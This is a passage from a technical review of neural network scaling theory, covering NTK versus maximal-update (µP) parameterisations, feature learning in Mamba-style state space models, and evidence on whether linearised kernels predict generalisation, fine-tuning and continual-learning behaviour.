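The initial network depends only on the sum $a_l + b_l$, but the split between $a_l$ and $b_l$ matters once training starts. Raising $a_l$ by $\theta$ and lowering $b_l$ by $\theta$ leaves the initial weights alone and multiplies each update to $W^l$ by $n^{-2\theta}$. The exponents therefore give each layer its own learning rate. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) lists the resulting initial variances and learning rates for the common rules:

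| Weights | Standard | NTK | Maximal update (µP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | $1$, rate $\eta/n$ | $1$, rate $\eta$ | $1$, rate $\eta n$ |
| Hidden layers | $1/n$, rate $\eta/n$ | $1/n$, rate $\eta/n$ | $1/n$, rate $\eta$ |
| Readout | $1/n$, rate $\eta/n$ | $1/n$, rate $\eta/n$ | $1/n^2$, rate $\eta/n$ |

µP, the rule that Yang and Hu propose, starts the readout smaller by a factor $\sqrt n$ and trains the hidden layers $n$ times faster. In a simple recurrent network, $U$ would count as the input layer, $W$ as a hidden layer and $V$ as the readout.

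### One gradient step

A network with one hidden layer is enough to derive µP. Let

$$f(x) = n^{-a}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\phi(u_i\cdot x),$$

with all weights starting as standard Gaussians and a learning rate of $\eta n^k$. Take one gradient step on an example $(x,y)$, and let $\chi$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is $f(x)-y$ for squared loss. The weights change by

$$\Delta u_i = -\eta\chi\, n^{k-a}\, v_i\,\phi'(u_i\cdot x)\,x, \qquad \Delta v_i = -\eta\chi\, n^{k-a}\,\phi(u_i\cdot x).$$

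The input to each hidden unit therefore moves by an amount of order $n^{k-a}$.

The output moves by much more than any one unit. Before the step, $v_i$ and $\phi(u_i\cdot x)$ are independent, so the $n$ terms have random signs and their sum is of order $\sqrt n$. The step makes them dependent. Each unit's change contains a factor $v_i$, and the readout multiplies it by $v_i$ again. Since $v_i^2$ is never negative, the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their sum is of order $n$. If each unit moves only a little, the output at another input $x'$ changes by

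$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\chi\, n^{1+k-2a}\,\Theta(x',x),$$

where $\Theta$ is the NTK of this network. The output changes by a finite, non-zero amount only if $k = 2a-1$. Each hidden unit then moves by an amount of order $n^{a-1}$.

The choice of $a$ decides which limit results.

- At $a=\tfrac12$ the learning rate doesn't depend on the width. This is the NTK scaling, and units move by $1/\sqrt n$.
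- Between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the units' movement still vanishes as the width grows, and the output still follows the NTK.
- At $a=1$ the learning rate is $\eta n$, and every unit moves by an amount of order one. The network learns features. This scaling is equivalent to µP.
- Above 1, the hidden activities blow up if the learning rate is high enough to change the output. With a lower rate, the output never moves.

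At $a=1$ the infinitely wide network is a population of units, each described by its pair $(u,v)$:

$$f(x) = \mathbb E\big[v\,\phi(u\cdot x)\big], \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta\chi\,\phi(u\cdot x), \qquad u \leftarrow u - \eta\chi\, v\,\phi'(u\cdot x)\,x .$$

The average is over the random starting values, and the units affect one another only through the shared error $\chi$. Several groups had already found this limit, called the mean-field limit, in continuous time.

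The difference is easy to calculate for a linear network with the single input $x=1$. Under gradient flow with $\eta=1$, the output $f=\mathbb E[uv]$ and the kernel $K=\mathbb E[u^2+v^2]$ obey $df/d\tau = -\chi K$ and $dK/d\tau = -4\chi f$. Dividing one equation by the other gives $K\,dK = 4f\,df$. Since $K=2$ and $f=0$ at the start,

$$K = 2\sqrt{1+f^2}.$$

Infinite width does not by itself imply the lazy regime. Training this network to output 10 raises its kernel from 2 to 20.1, although the network is infinitely wide throughout. With the NTK scaling and an initial output near zero, the same calculation gives $K = 2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}$, which is 2.01 at a width of 10,000 and exactly 2 in the infinite-width limit.

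### Either features or a fixed kernel

For deeper networks, Yang and Hu summarise the exponents in one number,

$$r = \min(a_{\text{out}}+b_{\text{out}},\; 2a_{\text{out}}+c) + c - 1 + \min_{l}\big(2a_l + \mathbb 1[l=1]\big),$$

where "out" marks the readout and $l$ runs over the other layers. Training changes the last hidden layer by an amount of order $n^{-r}$. The first minimum measures how small the backward signal is, the terms in $c$ and $a_l$ account for the learning rate, and the $-1$ comes from the overlap between two hidden vectors, a sum of $n$ terms.

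A rule is stable if the activities start at order one and neither they nor the output blow up during training. Stability requires $r\ge0$. A rule is trivial if the output never changes in the limit. Every stable, non-trivial rule gives either feature learning, when $r=0$, or gradient descent with a fixed kernel, when $r>0$, but not both. Standard scaling and NTK scaling both have $r=\tfrac12$, and µP has $r=0$. µP is the only stable rule under which every layer learns as much as stability allows.

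Standard scaling gives a kernel limit because of its readout. In a linear network $f = VWh$, a step of size $\eta_W$ on $W$ changes the output by $\eta_W\chi\,|V|^2|h|^2$. The readout has length about 1 and $|h|^2$ is of order $n$, so the learning rate must shrink like $1/n$. The hidden layer then changes by a multiple of $V$, whose entries have size $1/\sqrt n$. Yang and Hu checked this on CIFAR-10 with a network with two hidden layers, and found that the largest learning rate at which it still trained fell like $1/n$ under standard scaling and stayed constant under µP.

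Some of the theorem's conditions matter for recurrent networks:

- The proof covers fully connected networks whose nonlinearity is the hyperbolic tangent or a smoothed ReLU. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for other nonlinearities, but it fails for linear networks. If only the first layer of a linear network is trained, the features change and the output still follows a fixed kernel.
- The number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Other work has found that a large learning rate can push a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows like $\log n$.
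- The theorem describes the limit. Ordinary networks with standard scaling do learn features, and *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) attributes this to their finite width and to learning rates larger than the infinite-width analysis allows.

Feature learning also rules out treating $W$ and $W^\top$ as independent, a simplification that Yang used at initialisation to make the recurrent kernel tractable. After one training step, the activities entering $W$ contain a term $W^\top z$, where $z$ is an earlier backward signal. Multiplying by $W$ gives $WW^\top z$. Each of its entries contains the matching entry of $z$ times $\sum_j W_{ij}^2$, which tends to 1, so a copy of the old backward signal reappears in the forward pass. The Tensor Programs rules track these copies exactly, but this takes a lot of computation. With a polynomial nonlinearity,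 the number of terms to average grows exponentially with the number of training steps.

### Why pretraining brings nothing in the kernel limit

After pretraining a network on a large general dataset, practitioners often discard its readout and train a new one on the task of interest, keeping the hidden layers fixed. What the new readout learns depends on those layers only through the overlaps $h(x)\cdot h(x')/n$. In the kernel limit, pretraining changes each hidden activity by order $1/\sqrt n$, so the overlaps are the same as in the random initial network and the new readout learns exactly what it would have learned without pretraining.

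Yang and Hu prove that pretraining in the NTK limit is equally useless if the second stage trains the whole network or if a new deep network replaces the readout. They call this a "fatal weakness" of the NTK as a model of practical networks, because much of deep learning relies on pretraining.

The result applies when pretraining runs in the kernel limit. It is consistent with evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear, because that linearisation starts from pretrained weights.

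### Word vectors and handwritten characters

Yang and Hu tested the limits on two tasks that depend on learned representations. They used linear networks with one hidden layer because µP limits take a lot of computation. The µP limit of such a network is equivalent to a finite linear network whose width is the input dimension plus the output dimension, initialized with a fixed diagonal pattern instead of random weights.

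The first task was word2vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word. The network receives the average of the words around a gap in a sentence and learns to identify the missing word. The hidden vector for each word then represents it. The test is to complete analogies by adding and subtracting these vectors, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The training texts, text8 and fil9, come from a 2006 copy of Wikipedia.

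| Text | Vocabulary | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | µP limit | NTK and NNGP limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 71,291 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 142,276 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The kernel limits score zero because their word vectors keep their random initial values, so their answers are random guesses among tens of thousands of words, and no tuning could change that. The task is also about as hard as possible for frozen features, because each word enters as a separate symbol and the random vectors for separate symbols are unrelated. Kernels do much better on images, partly because similar images already have similar pixels.

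The µP limit is less than one percentage point above the network of width 1,024, so the infinite-width theory describes a network of ordinary size quite well in this case. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reviews wider evidence that finite µP networks stay close to their limit over long training, while finite networks with NTK scaling behave qualitatively differently from their own limit.

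The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network sees one example of each of five characters and must then classify new drawings of them, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. It first trains on many such tasks with MAML, a method that looks for weights that adapt well after a few gradient steps. The theorem on pretraining doesn't determine the result here, because MAML keeps the readout. A linear network with eight hidden units reached 64.54%, against 41.68% for the kernel limits of the same architecture. Accuracy rose with width towards the µP limit. This limit also beat the kernels of a ReLU network, so learning features helped more on this task than having a nonlinearity.

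Neither experiment involves a recurrent network, and word2vec ignores the order of the context words. The experiments show that infinitely wide networks can learn useful representations, but they don't test whether µP describes a hidden state that carries information through time.

### State space models fall outside the framework

µP starts the recurrent matrix $W$ at the usual scale, so it doesn't cure the instability that Seleznova found in linear recurrences longer than about $\sqrt n$ steps. State space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid a dense random matrix altogether. These are recurrent layers with a linear state update,

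$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t, \qquad \bar A = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar B = (\bar A - I)A^{-1}B .$$

The matrix $A$ is diagonal and starts at fixed values, in one version $-1,-2,\dots,-n$, so each entry of the state decays at its own rate. The step size $\Delta$ sets how much time passes between inputs. Mamba recomputes $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from every input, using trained matrices $W_B$ and $W_C$ for the first two. Each input has $m$ channels, and Mamba gives each channel its own state vector.

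*On Feature Learning in Structured State Space Models* (Vankadara, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the Tensor Programs framework can't express these models' layers. Every operation the framework allows produces vectors whose entries all have the same variance. In S4, the factor $A^{-1}$ divides the $k$-th entry of the state by about $k$, so the variances differ from the start.

If the entries of $Bx_t$ all have size one, the decay keeps the squared length of the state to roughly $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$, which never exceeds $\pi^2/6$. A state with entries of order one would have a squared length of order $n$, so under standard scaling the typical entry shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

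Vankadara and colleagues correct the initial scales of Mamba's weights. The squared length of Mamba's state is proportional to $\sigma_B^2 m$, where $\sigma_B$ is the initial standard deviation of $W_B$. Setting this to $n$ gives $\sigma_B = \sqrt{n/m}$. The output has standard deviation proportional to $\sigma_B\sigma_C m$, so keeping it at order one requires $\sigma_C = 1/\sqrt{nm}$. One step of gradient descent changes the state by an amount proportional to the learning rate of $W_B$ times $\sqrt{m/n}$. Matching this change to the state's length of $\sqrt n$ gives a learning rate proportional to $n/\sqrt m$. The same reasoning for the output gives the learning rate of $W_C$.

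| | Standard | µP as usually applied | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial scale of $W_B$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\min(1,\sqrt{n/m})/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt{n/m}$ |
| Initial scale of $W_C$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $\min(1,\sqrt{n/m})/\sqrt m$ | $1/\sqrt{nm}$ |
| Learning rate of $W_B$ | $1$ | $n/m$ | $n/\sqrt m$ |
| Learning rate of $W_C$ | $1$ | $n/m$ | $1/(n\sqrt m)$ |

The correction makes $W_B$ larger than under standard scaling by a factor $\sqrt n$, and $W_C$ smaller by the same factor. If $n$ and $m$ grow together under ordinary µP, the states and their updates vanish while the outputs keep the right size, so the state part of the layer becomes lazy. Some implementations use the simpler formula $\bar B = \Delta B$, which omits the factor $A^{-1}$. Ordinary µP then gives states of the right size, but the outputs explode. For this formula, the corrected initial scale of $W_B$ is $1/\sqrt m$, the same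 as the standard one.

Vankadara and colleagues trained Mamba models with three blocks on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In ten repeated runs at each model size, only the corrected scaling kept the states, the outputs and the updates of both at a stable size as the model grew. The paper describes the states under standard scaling as exploding, but in its own derivation the entries of the initial states shrink when the factor $A^{-1}$ is used and keep a stable size with the simpler formula.

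In longer runs of 20,000 steps, both ordinary µP and the corrected version reached a much lower test loss than standard scaling, whose results got worse beyond a certain width. The corrected version was more stable at high learning rates. Under both versions, the best learning rate stayed about the same from small models to large ones, even though the states under ordinary µP are lazy in the limit. A learning rate that transfers across widths is therefore weak evidence that every part of a model learns features. Vankadara and colleagues ran these larger experiments only once.

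It is also unclear how much the correction matters at practical sizes. The decay with $k$ begins only around $k = 1/\Delta$, and Mamba starts $\Delta$ between 0.001 and 0.1. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the sixteenth entry of the state is only 7% smaller than the first, and the decay becomes clear only beyond the hundredth. Vankadara and colleagues saw strong finite-size effects and used unusually large states, eight times the number of channels, to show the predicted scaling. Their proofs let $m$ grow first and then $n$, cover a single gradient step, and assume that the rest of the network uses µP. The researchers don't prove that state space models obey a dichotomy like Yang and Hu's.

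### Feature selection in a simplified Mamba block

A scaling analysis shows how much the states change, but not what they learn. Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, studied what the gate learns in a single Mamba layer with the state update

$$H_t = (1-g_t)\,H_{t-1} + g_t\, b_t x_t^\top, \qquad g_t = s(w\cdot x_t),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function, $w$ is the trained gating vector and $b_t$ is a linear function of the input. The gate works like the update gate of a GRU. A small ReLU network reads the layer's outputs and classifies the sequence as positive or negative. The gating vector starts at zero, so every gate starts at one half.

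Each token, or element of the sequence, is a noisy copy of one of $d$ perpendicular patterns. Two of these patterns, $o_+$ and $o_-$, determine the label, and the rest are filler. In the majority task, the label depends on which of the two appears more often. In the locality task, each sequence contains both patterns twice, and the label depends on which pattern's two copies are closer together.

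In the majority task, gradient descent turns the gating vector towards both informative patterns and leaves it almost unchanged along the filler. In the locality task, the vector's components along the informative patterns stay near zero, while its component along the filler becomes negative. In both tasks, the gate learns to admit informative tokens more readily than filler, and simulations on synthetic data showed the same behaviour.

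The theorems guarantee zero loss on new data, with high probability, if the noise is below order $1/d$ and the ReLU network is wider than about $d^2$. For the majority task with sequences of length $T$, the number of training examples $N$ and gradient steps $K$ must satisfy

$$N \gtrsim \frac{T^2 d}{\eta^2(\alpha_r-\alpha_c)^2}, \qquad K \sim \frac{T^2}{\eta\,(\alpha_r-\alpha_c)^2},$$

where $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_c$ are the fractions of tokens that carry the correct pattern and the misleading one. Doubling the gap between them cuts both numbers to a quarter. By the end of this training the bound on the gating vector's alignment is of order $T^2$, so the gate has moved far from one half and the layer is not lazy.

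In the locality task, $2^{-D_+} - 2^{-D_-}$ replaces the gap, where $D_+$ is the distance between the two $o_+$ tokens in positive sequences and $D_-$ is their distance in negative ones. The powers of two appear because the initial gates halve the state at every step. If $D_-$ is 20, increasing $D_+$ from 2 to 10 multiplies the number of training steps the guarantee requires by about 256 and the number of examples by about 65,000. The guarantee is therefore useful for short-range structure but not for informative tokens that are far apart.

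Success on the majority task is weaker evidence of feature learning than success on the locality task. A linear classifier applied to the average token can solve the majority task, so that task doesn't require a trained gate. The same classifier can't solve the locality task, because the average token is the same for both labels apart from noise. Shandirasegaran and colleagues don't prove that a fixed kernel would fail on either task.

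The theorems assume that only the gating vector and the first layer of the ReLU network are trained, while $W_B$, $W_C$ and the final readout stay at their initial values. They also assume a single-layer model without residual connections or normalisation, and data containing orthogonal patterns for the gate to detect.

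## Whether linearised models predict generalisation, 2020 to 2026

Yang and Hu's word-vector test shows that a fixed kernel fails when the goal is to learn a representation. Often people only want correct answers on new data, and a kernel might still predict those well even if the network's hidden activities change during training. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers and pretrained language models, which are not recurrent, so the results bear on the RNTK only by analogy.

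### How fast the error falls

A network can have lower test error than its kernel on a large dataset but higher test error on a small one, so comparing them at one size is of limited use. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. On many tasks, test error falls roughly like $N^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, so a larger $\beta$ means that error falls faster as data is added.

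Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of small, realistic images from a generative model. They compared a convolutional network with its empirical NTK at initialisation and its infinite-width NTK. All three used the NTK scaling and the same optimiser settings, so they would coincide at infinite width. The last column of the table is $2^{1/\beta}$, the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error.

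| Model | $\beta$ | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | 12 times |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | 12 times |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 | 14 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times |

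Because these differences compound, cutting the error to an eighth takes about 900 times as much data for the 64-channel network and about 17,000 times as much for the infinite-width kernel. The gap also remained with training on the full dataset at each step, with training without momentum and with training without early stopping.

The network's advantage over its kernel has to disappear at some width, because the network turns into its kernel as width grows to infinity. With 4,000 training images, the network improved with width at first and then got worse, approaching the kernel's error. The decline was clearer on a second task, deciding whether a house-number digit is odd or even, where Vyas and colleagues could train networks with up to 4,096 channels. The kernel theorems require the width to be much larger than the dataset, and practical networks are nearly always narrower than that.

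Fort and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the empirical NTK changes quickly over the first few epochs and then much more slowly, which left open the possibility of using a kernel from slightly later in training. Vyas and colleagues found no such slowdown in the kernel's test error when they plotted it against training time, with both on logarithmic scales. The network and its starting kernel behaved alike for about 140 batches, or half an epoch. After that, the kernel extracted from the network kept improving at a steady rate until the run ended at 32 epochs, with training error below 5%.

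The kernel of a fully trained network describes it well, but can be computed only after training. Refitted to the same training data, this kernel performs about as well as the network. Its quality depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues fitted such kernels to 500 images each, and the kernels kept improving as the networks they came from were trained on more images, up to about a million. Using a kernel from a network trained on any fixed number of images doesn't work either. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had scaling exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097.

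Both tasks are two-way image classifications, and Vyas and colleagues claim only that such settings exist, not that every dataset behaves this way.

### Ranking tasks by difficulty

The kernel might get the error wrong and still get the order of tasks right. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, tested this using the alignment between a target function $g$ and the starting kernel $\Theta$,

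$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[g(x)\,\Theta(x,x')\,g(x')\big] = \big\|\mathbb E_x[g(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)]\big\|^2 .$$

If the network's output starts at zero, the second form is the squared length of the first gradient step towards $g$. Alignment is large when a small change to the starting weights can move the output substantially towards $g$.

Its link to difficulty takes one more step. Expand the target in the kernel's eigenfunctions, $g = \sum_j c_j\phi_j$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$. Then $\alpha(g) = \sum_j\lambda_jc_j^2$, while the number of examples a kernel method needs depends on the norm $\|g\|_\Theta^2 = \sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

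$$\|g\|_\Theta^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\sum_j c_j^2\big)^2}{\alpha(g)} .$$

A task with low alignment is therefore always hard, but one with high alignment can be hard too. If 99% of $g$'s squared size lies on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and the remaining 1% on one with eigenvalue 0.0001, the alignment is 0.99 but the squared norm is about 101.

In the first experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with the signs of the kernel's eigenfunctions. When the eigenvalue was smaller, trained networks were less accurate, took longer to fit the labels and moved further from their starting weights. The order of difficulty was the same for the linearised models, which were much more accurate than the networks. Their higher accuracy is not very surprising, since the tasks came from the kernel.

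The second experiment used linear targets, where the label depends on the position of the input along one direction. The kernel predicts which directions are easier for a convolutional network to learn, and the results matched that prediction. The networks were far more accurate than their linearised versions. The predicted ranking of directions held in both experiments, but in the first the linearised versions were more accurate.

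The gap between networks and their linearised versions also depends on the size of the dataset. On a task that splits the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, some networks did much better than their linearised versions, but mostly with larger training sets. The weights don't have to move far to fit a few examples, so the linear approximation stays accurate. Arora and colleagues had also found kernels competitive on small datasets. The RNTK's lead on 56 time-series datasets, nearly all with fewer than 1,000 training samples, fits this pattern.

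Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also found that training mostly increases the kernel's alignment with the target and does little to its relative alignment with other functions. When they trained a network to predict the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel, alignment with that function grew far more than alignment with any of the others in the first 1,000. This change in the kernel speeds up training but can reduce accuracy on new data. On the 400th eigenfunction, a model linearised around a trained network's final weights fitted the training labels much faster than one linearised around the initial weights, but was much less accurate on new images. On the task with two groups of five classes, the same kind of change greatly improved some models.

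### What a fixed kernel can transfer

Yang and Hu's theorem says that pretraining in the NTK limit leaves nothing useful in the hidden layers. If the network keeps its readout, though, it does start the second task with its old output $f_{\text{old}}$. From the solution for a constant kernel, training to the end on new targets $y$ gives

$$f(x) = f_{\text{old}}(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(y - f_{\text{old}}(X)\big),$$

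which is kernel regression on whatever the old output gets wrong.

This helps if the new task is nearly the same as the old one. But suppose the network learned $g$ perfectly and the new target is $-g$. Because the regression is linear, the error at every new input is exactly twice what it would have been starting from zero. Pretraining makes things worse even though the two tasks depend on the same properties of the input. For a kernel to benefit, a shared feature, such as eyes, has to push the output in the same direction in both tasks.

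One objection is that features can be linear combinations of units, as interpretability researchers often find, and many tiny changes could add up along the right combination. This sum is easy to calculate in the last hidden layer, where each unit changes by about $v_i\,c(x)/\sqrt n$. Here $v_i$ is the unit's initial readout weight and $c(x)$ is the same for every unit. If the vector of coefficients has length 1, a typical combination shifts by order $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows, but the combination along $v$ shifts by order one.

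The objection is correct that some combinations change. But the one that changes here, $v\cdot h/\sqrt n$, is the network's own output up to the small change in the readout. Its change is a change in the answer to the old task, which the formula above already accounts for. A new readout trained on all the units depends on the overlaps $h(x)\cdot h(x')/n$, which do not change.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) make a stronger version of the objection in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, with text data. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, the corpus from the word2vec test, and measured how far the last hidden layer moved.

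| | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |

They also prove that the overlap $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ between two inputs changes during training and conclude that the contrast between "lazy" and "feature" learning is too simple.

The proof does not show that transfer survives in the NTK limit. The overlap is a sum over $n$ units and so has size $n$, but its change in the limit is of order one, so the change vanishes after dividing by $n$ as the width grows. The measurements are also hard to reconcile with the limit. In the limit, the length of the change should level off with width and the largest single change should shrink, but both increased. These networks were probably learning features.

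St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that Yang and Hu's test was harsh. A ReLU layer would have made the starting vectors for different words correlated. But at infinite width that correlation is the same for every pair of different words, so it can't be used to tell which words are alike.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

The kernel performs better when computed from a network that has already learned features. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that regression with the empirical NTK of a pretrained network came within six percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same holds for text, using 14 language tasks and models pretrained to fill in missing words.

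Two conditions define kernel behaviour in their paper. Each training step must change the output by about as much as its first-order approximation predicts, and the gradient must stay close to its value before fine-tuning. They also needed a new kernel, because people fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. Early in training Adam acts much like moving every weight by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. With $\theta_0$ now standing for the pretrained weights, the matching kernel is

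$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big).$$

It covers the early stage only. Littwin and Yang found that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

Malladi and colleagues found that the kernel did well only when the task was posed with a meaningful prompt, not by attaching a new classifier to the model. For a film review, this can mean adding "It was ___" after the text and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". When the kernel did well, its dynamics often described the course of fine-tuning too.

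Their explanation is that a good prompt turns the task into one the model can almost do already, so the error signal $\chi$ is small from the start and the weights barely have to move. The proof makes the strong assumption that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve the prompted task perfectly. A new classifier on top of the model can't satisfy this assumption because its error signal doesn't vanish.

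This evidence is about text and is probably the best there is for the kernel view, but it doesn't explain how the model got its features. The kernel gets them from pretraining, which would have produced none in the NTK limit.

Later work has made near-linear fine-tuning look like a consequence of the training settings. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that Malladi and colleagues' own results include cases where linearisation fails. They enforce it with a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights, and prove that

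$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \;\le\; 2L\,\|f_{\theta_0}(X)-y\|\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $t$ is training time here and $L$ bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. The weights therefore stay within a fixed distance however long training lasts. The bound on the gap between the real outputs and the linearised ones still grows with time. Too strong a penalty also hurts performance. When the approximation is good, the eigenvalues of the kernel before training correlate strongly with how well LoRA works, a method that fine-tunes a model by adding small low-rank matrices to its weights.

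Two studies from November 2026 checked the kernel on current models. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured the empirical NTK of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 256 samples, before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It concludes that this training is lazy, and the features of several models also rotated very little. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a similar check on LLaMA-3-8B. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) argues instead that laziness depends on the learning rate. It says that small rates keep the model near its pretrained features, while large ones push fine-tuning into the rich regime, especially if the loss curves sharply around the pretrained weights.

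### Blaming the optimiser

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, accepts that kernels do worse than networks but denies that missing features are the reason. Write an infinitely wide network as

$$f(x) = \int \rho(\omega)\,g_\omega(x)\,M(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $\omega$ stands for the weights of one hidden unit, $\rho$ for their density, $g_\omega(x)$ for the unit's activity and $M(\omega)$ for its readout weight. Training the hidden units moves them around and so changes $\rho$. But the output depends on $\rho$ and $M$ only through their product, so a change in $M$ can have the same effect. Every possible unit exists from the start, and the readout only has to pick the useful ones.

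The argument holds for what the network can express, but it doesn't establish how much data the readout needs to find the useful units. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction, so useful units exist at infinite width but contribute very little to the kernel. Sernau adds that gradient descent on the readout stops only when no small change in $M$ would reduce the loss. But when many solutions fit the training data, two methods can both reach zero training loss and differ on new data, as the lazy and rich solutions of Woodworth and colleagues' model do.

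Sernau trained a six-layer transformer for 40,000 steps on text from C4, a collection of web pages, using different versions of its feedforward blocks. A kernel version that imitated plain gradient descent did worse than an ordinary block whose first matrix was frozen. Neither could learn features inside the block, so feature learning there does not explain the gap. A kernel version with Adam-like updates closely matched the frozen block over a wide range of widths.

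This shows that a weak optimiser can make a kernel look worse than it should, but the result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Why Feature Learning Doesn't Matter as Much as You Think*, suggests. Sernau argues from theory that the kernel and the fully trained block should agree at infinite width, but leaves the experiment to future work. Only the feedforward blocks changed, so the attention layers could presumably still learn features. The kernel model also trains only the readout, so its kernel is really an NNGP kernel. The optimiser can't explain Vyas and colleagues' results on images, because they trained the network and both kernels with the same one.

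It is unclear how the effects of the optimiser and feature learning combine. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how the optimiser shifts the scaling exponent in a model with fixed random features, and notes that feature learning could amplify or dampen the shift. The evidence from real models conflicts. Muon, a newer optimiser, gave large gains at moderate scale but smaller ones in a model with 1.2 billion weights.

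### More change is not better features

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) distinguish how much a network's features change from how much that change helps, two quantities that people often confuse. They measure feature change in several ways, including the distance between the NTK before and after training, and define the benefit as the kernel's test error minus the network's.

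One study tested whether change in the NTK predicts generalisation by training networks on real labels and on randomly shuffled ones, where nothing useful can be learned. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the NTK changed in the same way in both cases. The study also used staircase functions, which are sums of products in which each product brings in a new variable, such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$. On these functions, the NTK changed more with real labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference, with no corresponding change in test error. A measure based on the last hidden layer did not distinguish real labels from shuffled ones on either task.

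Networks still have an advantage over kernels. On staircase functions, the networks' test error fell below the kernel's by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples, which Göring and colleagues attribute to better features. On CIFAR-10, the two stayed close up to about 10,000 examples. Göring and colleagues reject the inference that a network has learned something useful because its kernel changed a lot. The same caution is reasonable when measuring how much a recurrent network's hidden states move, though the experiments include no sequences.

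### Feature learning and forgetting

Feature learning also has a cost when the data change over time. Suppose a network learns one task and then trains on a second. Let $\Delta$ be the target minus the output, and $\mathcal L_1$ the squared loss on the first task. The equation for learning under gradient flow then gives, with $\eta=1$,

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_1}{d\tau} = -\sum_{\mu\in\text{task 1}}\;\sum_{\alpha\in\text{task 2}} \Delta_\mu\,\hat\Theta_\tau(x_\mu,x_\alpha)\,\Delta_\alpha .$$

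Forgetting depends on the kernel between the two tasks. This kernel stays fixed throughout training in a lazy network, but training on each task changes it in the rich regime.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied the degree of feature learning with a parameter $\gamma_0$, where 0 is the lazy limit and 1 is µP. When an image network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes together, more feature learning always lowered the test error. When the classes arrived as a sequence of tasks, the best $\gamma_0$ was about 0.1. Forgetting was low and nearly flat below a threshold and rose steeply above it. The best $\gamma_0$ was also about 0.1 on a sequence of digit tasks with differently scrambled pixels, and was the same at every width.

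The choice of scaling helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether larger networks forget less. Widening a network under the NTK scaling made it lazier and reduced forgetting, but under µP width made no difference.

The best $\gamma_0$ moved towards 1 as the tasks became more similar. On TinyImageNet, a larger set of images, forgetting fell again at high $\gamma_0$ when each task contained many classes. Graldi and colleagues suggest that the network learned features in the first task that suited the later ones, and that its features hardly changed after that. Malladi and colleagues found something similar in fine-tuning, where a network that had learned features in one phase trained almost linearly in the next.

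All of these experiments used images and concerned forgetting between tasks, which is a different problem from a recurrent network losing an early input before the end of a sequence.

### The kernel as a solvable case

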